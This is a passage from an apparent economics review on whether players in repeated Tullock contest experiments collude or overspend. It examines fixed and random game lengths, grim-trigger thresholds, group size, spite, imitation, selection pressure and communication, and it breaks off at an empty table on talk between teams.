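Masiliūnas and Nax rematched players to make collusion difficult, and no group in the contest settled on spending close to zero. They rematched players within groups of four, so players met the same people several times but could not tell whom they were facing. A modest shortfall in spending can thus come from how an experimenter describes the game. The contest wording was modelled on that of the Nottingham experiments, so the same wording may have raised spending there. It would have affected partners and strangers alike, and would matter mainly for comparisons with the equilibrium.

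### Twelve hundred rounds

One experiment did produce spending far below the equilibrium even though the players knew the game would end. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) studied a Cournot market, but with a demand curve that makes the game equivalent to a proportional-prize contest. In that contest, the prize was worth 120. Each player in a pair could spend between 1 and 60, with an equilibrium of 30, and each player in a group of three could spend between 1 and 40, with an equilibrium of about 27. Players did not know how their choices determined their payoffs, but after each round they saw what everyone had chosen and earned. They played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each.

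For the first 50 rounds the players competed very hard, as in earlier experiments of that length. Then they began to spend less. After 100 rounds they were often near the equilibrium, but their spending kept falling. Pairs ended up close to the minimum, and groups of three were on average far below the equilibrium. Friedman and colleagues would have reported fierce competition and no collusion if they had stopped after 60 rounds.

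The players reached collusion through simple habits rather than the reasoning behind a grim trigger. Friedman and colleagues find that they never learned the best response. At first they copied whoever earned the most. Later they combined two habits. They moved towards what the others were choosing, and they kept changing their own choice in the same direction while their earnings rose, then reversed when earnings fell. Matching makes a breach unprofitable, because the rival follows within seconds and both then spend more for the same share. It also makes an agreement easy to repair, because the rival follows a cut just as readily.

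Players in a lottery contest have much less chance to learn in this way, because each round's earnings depend mostly on who wins the draw. A player who spends a little less can't tell from the result whether it was a good idea. Four-second rounds also keep the gain from a breach small, and few real contestants can respond to each other so quickly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the Nottingham players would have colluded if they had played for longer, though it does show that 60 rounds can be too few to see where play will settle.

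These players cooperated for hundreds of rounds and stopped only when the end was close, which also does not fit the theory of games with a known end.

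## Experiments with an uncertain end

When chance decides after every round whether the same players meet again, they can in theory keep their effort low if another meeting is likely enough. In three Tullock contest experiments with this design, average spending was still above the one-shot equilibrium. But in the two that varied how long players could expect to keep meeting, those who could expect more rounds together spent less.

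### A stopping rule in place of patience

Students in a laboratory have little reason to discount money they could earn a minute later, so experimenters use the probability of another round as the discount factor. This probability must stay constant so that an agreement worth keeping in the first round is equally worth keeping in the tenth. At 0.8, for example, players in any round expect five rounds, counting the current one. Most games are still short. At 0.5, half end after one round, and even at 0.8 only about one in ten lasts longer than ten rounds.

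Short games give experimenters little chance to see how players respond to each other. Deck and colleagues therefore had every pair play at least 12 rounds before learning how long their game was. The length had been set in advance by rolling a die until a six came up, and only the rounds up to the six counted for payment. A player in the seventh round didn't know whether it counted, so it made sense to play as if it did.

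A supergame is a sequence of rounds against the same rival. Participants usually play several, with a new rival each time, so that they can learn from experience. In the experiments with pairs, nobody met the same rival in two supergames, and the matching also prevented a participant's behaviour from indirectly affecting how later rivals treated them.

### Why first-round choices matter most

Experimenters test whether an uncertain end itself affects behavior by comparing a game that lasts five rounds on average with one that always lasts five. In the first round, players in both games expect the same number of rounds. By the second round, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of uncertainty, because players in the fixed game have four rounds left, while those in the random game still expect five.

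Brookins and colleagues therefore concentrated on the first round of each supergame, as Dal Bó had done in a 2005 experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. Players make first-round choices before their rival has acted, so a low effort can't be a response to this particular rival's behaviour. Looking only at first rounds also gives a supergame of 13 rounds the same weight as one that ends after a single round. But first-round choices don't show whether an agreement lasts, and a player may open with a low effort just to exploit the rival later.

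### How large a difference to expect

In Brookins and colleagues' experiment, efforts had to be whole numbers, so the critical continuation probability for full collusion under a grim trigger was 0.663. Full collusion was therefore an equilibrium at a probability of 0.8 but not at 0.5.

This test is less sharp than it looks, because a grim trigger can sustain an effort as low as 3.3 each even at a continuation probability of 0.5, compared with zero at 0.8. Effort in the two conditions would differ by only 3.3 units each if every pair found its best agreement, and not at all if no pair found any.

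Players' doubts about each other could make a larger difference. Suppose again that the rival will either follow a grim trigger, now at some agreed effort, or spend 30 in every round. The table shows how likely the rival must be to follow the grim trigger for the player to do better by following it too than by spending 30 in every round.

| Agreed effort | Required chance at 0.5 | Required chance at 0.8 |
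|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot be sustained | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% |

At a continuation probability of 0.5, a player should try an agreement on 10 only if the rival is at least 50% likely to go along. At 0.8, a one-in-eight chance is enough, because the player still loses only 10 units if the rival doesn't go along, while the gain if the rival does lasts longer. More people should therefore try a low effort when they expect the contest to last longer. How many more depends on what they believe about their rivals, which the theory does not specify.

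### Pairs competing for 120

In the 2018 working paper, Brookins and colleagues reported results from 240 participants at Chapman University in California. Each played ten supergames, in either a lottery or a proportional-prize contest. Some supergames ended at random, with a 0.5 or 0.8 probability of another round after each one. Others always lasted two or five rounds, to match the average lengths at those probabilities. After every round, players saw what the rival had spent. The table gives average effort in the first rounds.

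| Contest | Expected length | Random end | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2 rounds | 43.1 | 39.3 |
| Lottery | 5 rounds | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Proportional prize | 2 rounds | 51.8 | 48.5 |
| Proportional prize | 5 rounds | 40.1 | 33.7 |

All eight averages are above the equilibrium of 30, although the two for longer lotteries are close to it.

When the end was random, players in the lottery who expected five rounds spent about 11 units less than those who expected two. In the proportional-prize contest, the difference was about 12 units. Both differences are significant at the 5 per cent level in the simplest comparison, but the working paper concluded that there was little evidence that the longer future had an effect.

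In the lottery contest, the difference between the two conditions faded over the rounds. A regression that allowed for learning put it at 12 units in the first round and nearly zero by the eighteenth. In the proportional-prize contest, the difference was no longer statistically significant once Brookins and colleagues controlled for gender and attitudes to risk. They attributed the difference to the different mix of men and women in the two conditions, since women spent more than men in this kind of contest.

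The working paper's averages don't support that explanation. Men spent 31 when they expected five rounds and 43 when they expected two, while women spent 45 and 58. The difference is therefore about 12 units for men and 13 for women. The condition with the longer future also had slightly more women, which should have raised spending there and made the difference smaller. The controls may instead have removed the significance because 55 of the 240 participants had no usable measure of risk aversion and dropped out of the analysis.

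The difference in the lottery appears to fade when players are compared after the same number of rounds, but not when they are compared in the same supergame. By the twentieth round, players with a continuation probability of 0.5 were finishing their tenth and last supergame, while those with 0.8 were in their fourth or seventh, depending on the session. For players in their tenth supergame, the same regression gives efforts of about 33 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. This comparison is also flawed, because by then the players at 0.8 had played more than twice as many rounds. A straight regression line probably also exaggerates the late decline, since most of the fall in spending came in the first five supergames.

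The fixed-length games raise a more serious doubt about the effect of a longer future. With a known end, theory predicts the one-shot equilibrium whether a game lasts two rounds or five. Yet players spent less in five-round games than in two-round games, by 8 units in the lottery and 15 in the proportional-prize contest. The average difference is about 11, the same as with a random end. Some of the apparent effect of a longer future may therefore come from practice, because players made 50 or 51 choices in total in the longer games and 20 in the shorter ones. Players may also have cooperated in the five-round games despite the known end, as people often do in prisoner's dilemmas. Each fixed-length condition had only one session of 20 people, so these figures are rough.

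### What changed in the published version

Brookins and colleagues published the study in 2021 with conclusions much closer to the theory. They now reported that players spent less when they expected a longer future, though the effect weakened with experience. They also found that players spent less with a random end than with a fixed end and the same expected length.

The two versions differ less on the effect of a longer expected future than their summaries suggest. The 2018 lottery data already showed lower spending at a continuation probability of 0.8, and the difference shrank as players gained experience. The earlier version rejected the prediction because the difference shrank, while the later one treats the shrinking as a qualification.

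The findings on the random end changed. In 2018, lottery players spent practically the same with either kind of ending, and players in the proportional-prize contest spent about 6 units more when the end was random. But the experiment was too small to show that a random end has no effect in the lottery. The margin of error there was about 11 units in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction equal to a third of the equilibrium effort.

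The comparison of prize rules also changed between versions. In the 2018 version, players spent more under the proportional prize than under the lottery, most clearly at a continuation probability of 0.5. In the published version, players cooperated less under the proportional prize only in the longer treatments, where they played more contests. Because the result moved from the shorter games to the longer ones, it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

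Deck and colleagues describe the published results as close to the one-shot prediction with either kind of ending, and lower than people usually spend in contests played once. Meeting the same rival again seems to have removed most of the usual overspending, which benefits the players, but average spending did not fall well below the equilibrium in either version.

Some pairs could still have colluded successfully even when average spending was near 30. In the 2018 lottery data, unusually many players opened with exactly 20, especially when the end was random. If both players in a pair spend 20, each expects to earn 40 instead of 30, so some of these players may have been trying partial collusion while others overspent. But 20 is also a round number, and players chose it unusually often in fixed-length lotteries too.

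### Collusion within reach but not attempted

Deck and colleagues created better conditions for collusion. Their pairs competed for a prize of 1,000, and the chance of another round was 5/6, well above the critical value of 2/3. After each round, players saw how many raffle tickets the other had bought and what both had earned. The experiment had 80 participants at the University of Alabama, half of whom played four supergames of the ordinary lottery contest.

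In the ordinary contest, players spent 334 on average after the opening round, a third more than the equilibrium of 250. Each earned about 166 a round, compared with 250 in equilibrium and 500 under full collusion. Spending fell only a little with experience and was still 28 per cent above the equilibrium in the last supergame. Deck and colleagues conclude that their participants were not colluding.

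Players' reactions from round to round support this. A grim trigger, or milder retaliation, would make players spend more after their rival had spent more. Deck and colleagues estimate that an extra 100 tickets bought by the rival raised a player's purchase in the next round by less than 1 ticket if the player had lost and by about 3 if the player had won. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Players responded more to their own results. For every extra 100 tickets they had bought in the previous round, winners bought about 35 fewer and losers about 30 more. If players don't respond to each other's spending, they have no reason to hold back for fear of retaliation.

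One student bought no tickets in any round, and explained afterwards that he was unwilling to risk leaving with less than the starting sum. His rivals soon learned that they could win for certain with a very small purchase. Deck and colleagues excluded that session and ran another, because someone so averse to losses doesn't fit the model they were testing. The session still shows that a player gains little from restraint that doesn't depend on what the rival does.

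### When the winner starts ahead

The other 40 participants played a version in which the winner of each round carried over three fifths of the tickets they had bought in that round to the next. A winner who had bought 200 tickets, for example, started the next round with 120 free ones. Deck and colleagues had political campaigns in mind, where an incumbent benefits from earlier spending.

Their theory predicts that carry-over should slightly reduce total spending once play settles down. The previous winner needs fewer new tickets and should buy about 174, while the challenger should buy about 277, partly in the hope of carrying some over. The total of 452 is below the 500 predicted for the ordinary contest.

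Actual spending rose to about 499 per player, for previous winners and challengers alike. A pair therefore spent nearly the whole prize and together earned almost nothing. As players gained experience, a pair's total spending after the opening round rose from 957 in the first two supergames to 1,038 in the last two, so players lost money on average. In the opening round, when neither player had an advantage yet, the total rose from 915 to 1,192.

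Full collusion would have been as profitable as before, since players who buy no tickets have none to carry over. In the ordinary contest, a player who breaks an agreement to spend nothing needs only one ticket, and any more are wasted. With carry-over, extra tickets give that player a head start in the next round, when the rival is likely to retaliate.

Challengers bought about 17 fewer tickets for every extra 100 that the previous winner had bought in the last round, which suggests that a large advantage discouraged them. Deck and colleagues also describe previous winners as retaliating against challengers who spent heavily, but the evidence for this is weak. An extra 100 tickets bought by the challenger raised the winner's next purchase by only about 4, which is not statistically different from zero. The analysis does establish that winners and challengers responded differently.

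### Four players at the threshold

Brookins and Jindapon extended the design to groups of four, with the same continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and an equilibrium effort of 22.5. With four players, the critical discount factor for full collusion under a grim trigger is 0.8, or slightly less when efforts are whole numbers. Full collusion was therefore barely an equilibrium at 0.8, and a player with even a slight doubt about one of the three rivals did better to defect. At 0.5, the players could in theory have sustained efforts of about 8 each.

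Their slides from March 2024 report results for 92 participants at the University of Alabama, each of whom played ten supergames. In the first rounds, players spent about 28 on average at 0.8 and 39 at 0.5. The difference of 11 is almost the same as that between pairs in the lottery. The averages are 25 per cent and 74 per cent above the equilibrium.

Spending fell with practice in both conditions. At 0.8, first-round effort declined from about 38 in the first supergame to about 19 in the last, according to a straight line fitted to the data. At 0.5, it declined from about 52 to 26. The estimate of 19 is slightly below the equilibrium and is as close as any of these experiments come to collusion in the theory's sense. But it is the endpoint of that line, and a curve fitted to every round of the same sessions levels off at about 24.

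The effect of a longer expected future again depends on how one counts experience. The sessions with a continuation probability of 0.5 lasted only 14 or 15 rounds in all, while those at 0.8 lasted between 48 and 63. In Brookins and Jindapon's fitted curves, players who could expect a longer future begin by spending about 11 units less than the others, but by round 14 both groups spend nearly the same amount, 32 to 34 units.

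The difference in spending at the very start is the most telling evidence, because nobody had yet had any practice. It appears in the groups of four and, with less certainty, in the pairs. People seem to spend less from the outset when they expect to face the same rivals for longer. Only a fixed-length version could show whether the random end adds to this effect in groups of four. Brookins and Jindapon had planned one but had no results from it by the time of the slides.

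### Comparison with the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas have generally given the theory more support. Brookins and colleagues note that many, though not all, found more cooperation when players expected the game to last longer and when its end was uncertain. Two experiments on repeated contributions to a public good, in which players also had many options, supported the theory less. Brookins and colleagues infer that the theory predicts behaviour less well in more complex games.

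In 2018 they suggested that contestants may be too occupied with the uncertainty of winning to think about how long the game will last. Their own proportional-prize contests are evidence against this, because players spent more in them than in the lottery, even though those contests involve no luck once both players have chosen their efforts.

*Cooperation in indefinite games* (Smyth and Rodet, 2023) tested the role of complexity more directly by comparing the prisoner's dilemma with a game that gives each player three moves instead of two. A longer expected future significantly affected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the larger game it did so only after participants had gained experience, so even one extra move slowed learning.

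In contests, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a longer expected future seems to be strongest at the start and to weaken with experience. This may be because contestants begin by spending far too much. As they learn that this loses money, their spending falls towards the equilibrium whatever the expected length of the game, which may hide any difference in their willingness to cooperate. Nobody can overspend in a prisoner's dilemma, so this learning cannot affect the results there.

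Smyth and Rodet also found no significant difference between a random and a fixed end in either game. The 2018 result on this point may therefore not be specific to contests. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) cites an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues on prisoner's dilemmas in which players could change their move at any moment. There, a known end even produced more cooperation than a random one.

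### Group size when the threshold stays the same

Adding players to a contest raises the critical discount factor and requires each player to trust more people. Contest experiments can't separate these two effects, but prisoner's dilemma experiments can, because the experimenter can choose the payoffs freely.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann did this for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In their basic game, each player earns 14 if everyone cooperates and 10 if everyone defects. A player who defects alone earns 18, and one who cooperates alone earns 6. These payoffs are the same in every group, so the critical discount factor is always

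(18 − 14)/(18 − 10) = 1/2.

Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and each supergame ended at random after an average of 60 seconds.

Cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, the risk that the other players won't cooperate even though they could all gain by doing so. Suppose each player independently has an 80 per cent chance of starting cooperatively. The chance that all of a player's opponents start cooperatively is then 80 per cent in a pair, 51 per cent in a group of four and 17 per cent in a group of nine.

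The contest experiments fit this pattern. At a continuation probability of 0.8, first-round effort in the lottery was 7 per cent above the equilibrium in pairs and 25 per cent above it in groups of four. At 0.5, the figures were 44 and 74 per cent. But the pairs and the groups of four were students at different universities, in experiments run years apart, so group size may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

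Cooperation can be difficult even without doubts about other people. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew would follow a grim trigger strategy. Participants therefore had no uncertainty about their opponent and only had to work out whether cooperating was profitable at a given continuation probability. The results suggest that how well people carry out a strategy depends partly on their ability to reason through the problem. The calculation is harder in a contest, where a player must also work out which effort would be the most profitable deviation.

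In the version of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment most relevant to contests, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Intermediate levels should help in theory, but in the experiment they strongly reduced cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that these levels led to "an escalation of conflict rather than gradual cooperation". Contestants with 121 possible effort levels face a similar problem. If a rival spends 15 when the equilibrium is 30, one player may see an offer to cut back together, while another who had hoped for 5 may see a breach and retaliate.

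## Why people overspend in contest experiments

Players usually start by spending well above the one-shot equilibrium, so those who want to collude must cut their spending by more than the theory implies. Some causes of this overspending would also break up an agreement on low effort, but others would not make one harder to keep.

### The size of the excess

In Sheremeta's survey, the median excess over the equilibrium was 72 per cent, and the significant results ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. In several studies players lost money on average. The excess grows with the number of contestants and, up to a point, with the endowment (the money each player receives to spend or keep). The coefficients of the survey's regression, which Chowdhury and Marini reproduce, imply an excess of 43 per cent for pairs of strangers whose endowment equals the prize, and 84 per cent for groups of four. Sheremeta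 gives 22 per cent for pairs, but the coefficients yield that figure only for a contest with one player.

Newer meta-analyses reuse the survey's data, so they don't independently confirm its findings. In one, Chowdhury and Marini estimate that excess spending is about 45 percentage points higher in contests played once than in repeated contests among strangers, which suggests how much inexperience matters. Experience doesn't remove all of the excess. Sylwestrzak (2025) again found group spending above the prediction in all four versions of an experiment, although it fell over the rounds.

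Spending also varies widely between people. Some spend almost nothing and others spend more than the prize is worth. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which women spent 25 per cent more than men, and people who called religion very important in their daily lives spent 26 per cent less than others. In another, people who were more averse to losses spent less, but still more than the equilibrium amount. Someone who hopes to collude therefore can't assume that their rival will spend the average amount.

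### Winning for its own sake

Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, tested whether people will pay simply to win. Groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120, and players then bid once more, this time for a prize of zero. They knew that they would have to pay their bids and that the winner would receive nothing. More than 40 per cent still bid something. These players tended to have bid more for the real prize, with a rank correlation of 0.31.

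If winning gives a pleasure worth w, players in effect compete for V + w, and each spends (n − 1)(V + w)/n² in equilibrium. Players in the contests for 120 spent 34.1 on average instead of 22.5. To explain the whole difference, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth about 62, half as much as the prize. Some of the bids for a prize of zero may have come from people who thought the experimenter expected a bid, or who had misunderstood both contests. People also overspend when nobody wins. In an experiment described below, players who divided the prize in proportion to effort still spent 47 per cent more than the equilibrium amount.

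Pleasure in winning need not make an agreement harder to keep. If players enjoy every win equally, including a lucky draw after nobody has spent anything, the pleasure works like a larger prize, and the critical discount factor in a lottery contest doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The agreement is in more danger if people enjoy only a win they have spent something on. Take two players, a prize of 120 and a pleasure worth 60. Full collusion still gives each player 60 a round, but a breach is now worth almost 180 and a round of fighting 45. The critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to

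(180 − 60)/(180 − 45) = 0.89,

which is above the continuation probabilities of 0.8 and 5/6 in the experiments on collusion. Bids for a worthless prize don't reveal which kind of pleasure people feel. If it is the second kind, and 40 per cent of people feel it, only 36 per cent of random pairs and 13 per cent of random groups of four would be free of such players.

### Misjudged chances

People's tendency to overrate small chances and underrate large ones would not make pairs overspend. Sheremeta uses a standard formula for this tendency and finds that it lowers equilibrium spending in pairs from 25 to 13 per cent of the prize, because players with an even chance underrate what more effort would add to their chance of winning. With 15 players it raises spending, but only from about 6 to 7 per cent.

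A simpler possibility is that players don't fully understand how effort affects their odds of winning. Most experimenters explain the rule with a formula or a ratio. An experiment with 192 students in Britain and the United States compared this with a raffle, in which every penny bought a numbered ticket and the screen showed the winning number. Fixed groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 160, and equilibrium spending was 30 each. Players given the formula spent 51.7 on average and those given tickets spent 40.7, so the raffle cut overspending from 72 to 36 per cent above equilibrium. In the first round, before anyone could learn from playing, average spending was already 71 with the formula and 57 with tickets.

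The raffle brought players closer to the equilibrium but didn't lead them to collude. In each version, only 2 of the 24 groups averaged less than 30. Still, confusion about the odds could prevent an agreement from forming, because a player who doesn't see that equal cuts leave everyone's chances unchanged has no reason to propose them.

Another error is overconfidence. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who overestimate the effect of their own effort. In their model, an increase in overconfidence raises spending when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, and lowers spending when it is high. For example, if all players in a contest for a prize of 120 believe their own effort counts double, equilibrium effort rises from 22.5 to 28.8 in groups of four but falls from 30 to 26.7 in pairs.

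Overconfidence can destroy an agreement even in two-player contests, where it reduces spending. When both players expect to win two contests in three, they expect to earn 53 a round by competing, not much less than the 60 they would earn by agreeing to spend nothing. The critical discount factor therefore rises from 0.67 to 60/(120 − 53.3), or 0.9.

### Mistakes, endowments and group size

People who choose imprecisely will also overspend on average, because they usually have more room to err upwards than downwards. With an endowment of 120 and equilibrium spending of 22.5, a player can spend at most 22.5 too little but up to 97.5 too much. Economists model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones and expect others to do the same.

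Sheremeta tested whether spending depends on the endowment by changing only the endowment. Groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and players could spend the equilibrium amount of 22.5 each in both conditions. Players with 60 to spend averaged 29.3, and those with 40 averaged 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The two studies in the survey that found no significant overspending also had low spending limits. In one, players could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72.

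A larger endowment also makes players richer, which may change how much they care about the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017), in a comment on Sheremeta's survey, found that overspending rises with the endowment and then falls. Their coefficients imply that it peaks when the endowment is about one and a half times the prize. A low spending limit makes mistakes smaller, but a player can still break an agreement to spend nothing by spending a single unit. The limit also rules out the harshest punishment, in which everyone spends the full value of the prize for one round.

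*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) varied the number of players. In each of ten rounds at the University of Pittsburgh, groups of two, four or nine competed for a prize of 1,000. Every round, each player received an endowment of 1,200 and faced new rivals.

| Group size | Equilibrium effort | Average effort | Excess | Changes of effort towards the best response |
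|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 32% | 65% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 60% | 58% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 230% | 49% |

Players should have spent much less in larger groups, but group size made no significant difference to their average effort. Groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize in total. Against rivals who spent that much, the most profitable choice was to spend nothing. The last column shows how often players who changed their effort from one round to the next moved towards the best response to their rivals' previous choices. In pairs they usually did, but in groups of nine they did so no more often than chance.

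People overspend more because they choose poorly than because they misjudge their rivals. In a two-player contest, no guess about the rival's spending justifies spending more than the equilibrium amount. In a group of four, a player who expects the others to spend little could reasonably spend as much as a quarter of the prize, but that is only a third above the equilibrium. Sheremeta also reports an experiment in which two people decided together how much to spend. They spent 25 per cent less than individuals, as one would expect if discussion helps people notice mistakes.

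Mistakes are especially dangerous to an agreement to spend nothing, because nobody can spend less than zero, so every mistake is overspending and looks like cheating. The player who makes the mistake may barely notice it, even when it hurts the rival more. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 120 and each spends 30. If one doubles their effort to 60, that player's expected payoff falls by 10, but the rival's falls by 20. The rival may well see this as aggression and respond by spending more.

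Suppose that each player accidentally overspends in 5 per cent of rounds, that nobody can tell such a slip from a deliberate breach, and that everyone follows a grim trigger. A pair gets through about 90 per cent of rounds without a slip, so its agreement lasts only about ten rounds on average, even if the game never ends. Leaving aside the cost of the slips, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to about 0.74. A group of four gets through 81 per cent of rounds without a slip, and its critical discount factor rises from 0.8 to about 0.98. Players could forgive a first offence, but then anyone could cheat once and pass it off as a slip.

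### Doing better than the rival

Some people care how their earnings compare with other people's. The cleanest evidence comes from measuring this concern outside the contest. Sheremeta describes an experiment in which Balafoutas and colleagues had people choose between ways of dividing money and then compete at a task. Those whose choices showed spite or a dislike of inequality worked significantly harder in the contest. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 per cent of players behaved as status-seekers, and found that people spent less when they could see photographs of their rivals. Fallucchi and Renner point to the same motive, arguing that partners outspent strangers because they kept count of who was winning.

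Spite raises spending because each player values the rival's loss as well as their own win. Suppose that each of two players subtracts a fraction s of the rival's payoff from their own. In equilibrium, each spends (1 + s)V/4, where V is the prize. With a prize of 120 and s = ½, each spends 45 and earns 15 on average, whereas without spite each would spend 30 and earn 30. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) proves that mutual spite can only reduce the contestants' earnings and that mutual altruism can only increase them.

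Spiteful players gain less from an agreement because it also benefits the rival. For full collusion under a grim trigger, the critical discount factor becomes

2/(3 − s).

The minimum discount factor that sustains zero effort is 0.67 without spite, 0.8 at s = ½, and 1 when players care only about the difference between their earnings. Such players see no benefit in an agreement that raises both payoffs equally. Someone who dislikes being behind but takes no pleasure in being ahead is a safer partner, though even when both players keep to zero effort, the random draw leaves one of them 120 behind the other.

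### Copying whoever earns most

People can spend as if they were spiteful without feeling any spite. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, asked which effort would survive if more successful behaviour displaced less successful behaviour. An effort is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, nobody who tries another effort does better than the rest. They showed that Tullock contests have such an effort and that it differs from the one-shot equilibrium.

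If all n players compete in the same contest, success depends on a player's payoff minus the average payoff of the others. For a player who spends x against rivals who spend X in total, this is

V·x/(x + X) − x − [V·X/(x + X) − X]/(n − 1).

The rivals' chance of winning is whatever the player's own chance leaves over, so the expression equals

[n/(n − 1)]·V·x/(x + X) − x,

plus terms that the player can't affect. This is the payoff from an ordinary lottery contest for a prize of nV/(n − 1). Putting that prize into the equilibrium formula gives

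[(n − 1)/n²] × [nV/(n − 1)] = V/n.

The evolutionarily stable effort is therefore V/n, compared with (n − 1)V/n² in the one-shot equilibrium. When each player spends V/n, total effort equals the prize for any number of players. With two players and a prize of 120, each spends 60 and has an expected profit of zero.

| A spends | B spends | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
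| 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | −18 | −12 |

When A goes from 30 to 60, A ends up earning more than B because B's payoff falls further than A's. If B then copies A because A earned more, both spend 60 and earn nothing. Spending stops rising there, because a player who goes to 90 earns less than the other. If B returned to 30, B's payoff would rise from 0 to 10, but A's would rise to 20, so a player who copies the top earner would have no reason to copy B.

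Imitation undoes an agreement in the same way. If two players spend 10 each, both have an expected payoff of 50. If one tries 20, that player's expected payoff rises to 60 and the other's falls to 30. The other then copies the increase, and both expect 40. One player testing a higher amount, or making a mistake, is enough to start raising spending, even if nobody intends to break the agreement.

The incentive to raise effort depends on whom people compare themselves with. If 20 players meet in random pairs and success depends on rank among all 20, hurting one rival hardly helps, and the stable effort is only 31.6. People should therefore spend more when they compare themselves with a fixed partner than with a large group.

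Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that people would copy others if doing so meant a loss. With an exponent of 1.5, the stable effort for two players competing for a prize of 120 is 90 each. Each would lose 30 on average, though either could avoid the loss by spending nothing. Imitation also can't explain the largest overspending in experiments. It predicts an effort of 111 in groups of nine competing for 1,000, but Lim and colleagues found 326.

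### Replacing the lowest earner

In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) made survival in the experiment depend on relative success. Four players competed for 100 points, divided in proportion to effort, and each also received 100 points a round to spend or keep. After every round, there was a 10 per cent chance that a newcomer would replace one player. The newcomer replaced the player who had earned least in that round in one condition, and a randomly chosen player in the other. Each condition had 12 sessions of 14 people, and sessions lasted 96 rounds on average. Players earned money for the last round before each replacement, so those who survived longer could earn more.

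The threat of removal lowered spending. In theory, it should have raised spending from the one-shot equilibrium of 18.75 to the evolutionarily stable effort of 25, but people who faced no such threat were already spending more than 25.

| | Lowest earner leaves | Random player leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort, whole session | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Average effort after the third replacement | 25.0 | 27.7 |
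| Standard deviation after the third replacement | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Average gain or loss per round | −0.1 | −3.4 |

Selection lowered spending because it penalised efforts far from 25 in either direction. If three players spend 25 and the fourth spends 50, the fourth loses 10 points and the others lose 5 each. If the fourth spends 10, the fourth gains about 2 points and the others gain about 4 each. Either way, the fourth player earns least. Duffy and colleagues prove that a player who spends 25 always earns at least as much as the average of the others, whatever the others spend, and so can come last only in a tie.

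Selection seems to have worked mainly by changing who was playing. From their first rounds, people who went on to survive at least two replacements spent within 9 points of 25 on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who left sooner. When Duffy and colleagues predicted survival from early behaviour, newcomers in the two conditions looked almost identical. Survivors also moved slightly closer to 25 with practice.

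The fall in average effort is less certain than the much narrower spread of efforts, which is harder to attribute to chance. The difference in average effort is not statistically significant over whole sessions, and becomes significant only when the rounds before the third replacement are excluded. The calculation also treats people in the same session as independent, although they react to each other.

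Neither condition came near collusion, which would have earned each player 25 points a round. The threat of removal makes collusion even harder. If all four players spend nothing, they tie, and each has a one-in-four chance of leaving when a replacement comes. A player who spends a single point takes the whole prize and is certain to stay. One of the other three leaves instead and can no longer retaliate, and the newcomer does not know about the defection. Employees have a similar reason not to collude on low effort when their company dismisses its lowest-ranked staff each year.

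## Experiments with talk, payments and the chance to disarm

In most contest experiments, players can communicate only through the effort they choose. Rivals outside the laboratory can often talk, pay each other to stay out or agree on a truce. Economists have tested the effects of these options, but in games that differ in important ways. Some are contests between individuals for a fixed prize, while others are between teams, whose members also have to get each other to work. Production-and-conflict games have no outside prize, and players divide their own resources between earning income and seizing the other player's.

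### Talk between two rivals

Talk doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so in a single contest a selfish player should ignore a rival's promise to spend little. Talk is more clearly useful when rivals meet repeatedly, because they can use it to settle on one of many possible agreements or to explain that a high effort was a mistake.

Harbring (2006), in *The effect of communication in incentive systems*, tested two forms of communication in tournaments. Players who could exchange only limited messages tended to cheat each other, while those who could write e-mails cooperated about as steadily as people in a team-based pay system. According to Sutter and Strassmair (2007), in *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, two people competed in the tournament for a fixed prize, which went to whoever chose the higher effort, and e-mail cut effort to about a quarter of its level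 without communication.

Cheating is more tempting in such a tournament than in a lottery contest. If both players have agreed on an effort of 10, a player who chooses 11 is certain to win the tournament but would win a lottery contest only 11 times in 21. If talk can protect an agreement in the tournament, it could plausibly do so in a lottery contest too. We can only guess at the size of the effect, because lottery players also have to cope with luck.

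### Talk between and within teams

Sutter and Strassmair ran an experiment with 408 students in Innsbruck, who competed for ten rounds in contests between two teams of three. Each player chose an effort e between 0 and 100, which cost e²/100 points. Every unit of effort earned the team 1.5 points, which its members shared equally. Chance added or subtracted up to 40 units of output, and the team with the lower output then paid 90 points to the other.

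Effort in this game therefore helps a team win at the other's expense and also produces income, of which the person who works receives only a third. Players who care only about their own earnings choose 62.5 in equilibrium. A team that maximised its joint earnings would choose the maximum of 100. If all six players maximised their joint earnings, they would choose 75, because the payment between the teams would cancel out. Collusion between the teams here means lowering effort from 100 to 75, which is still above the equilibrium of 62.5.

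| Who could talk | Effort that maximises the talkers' joint earnings | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
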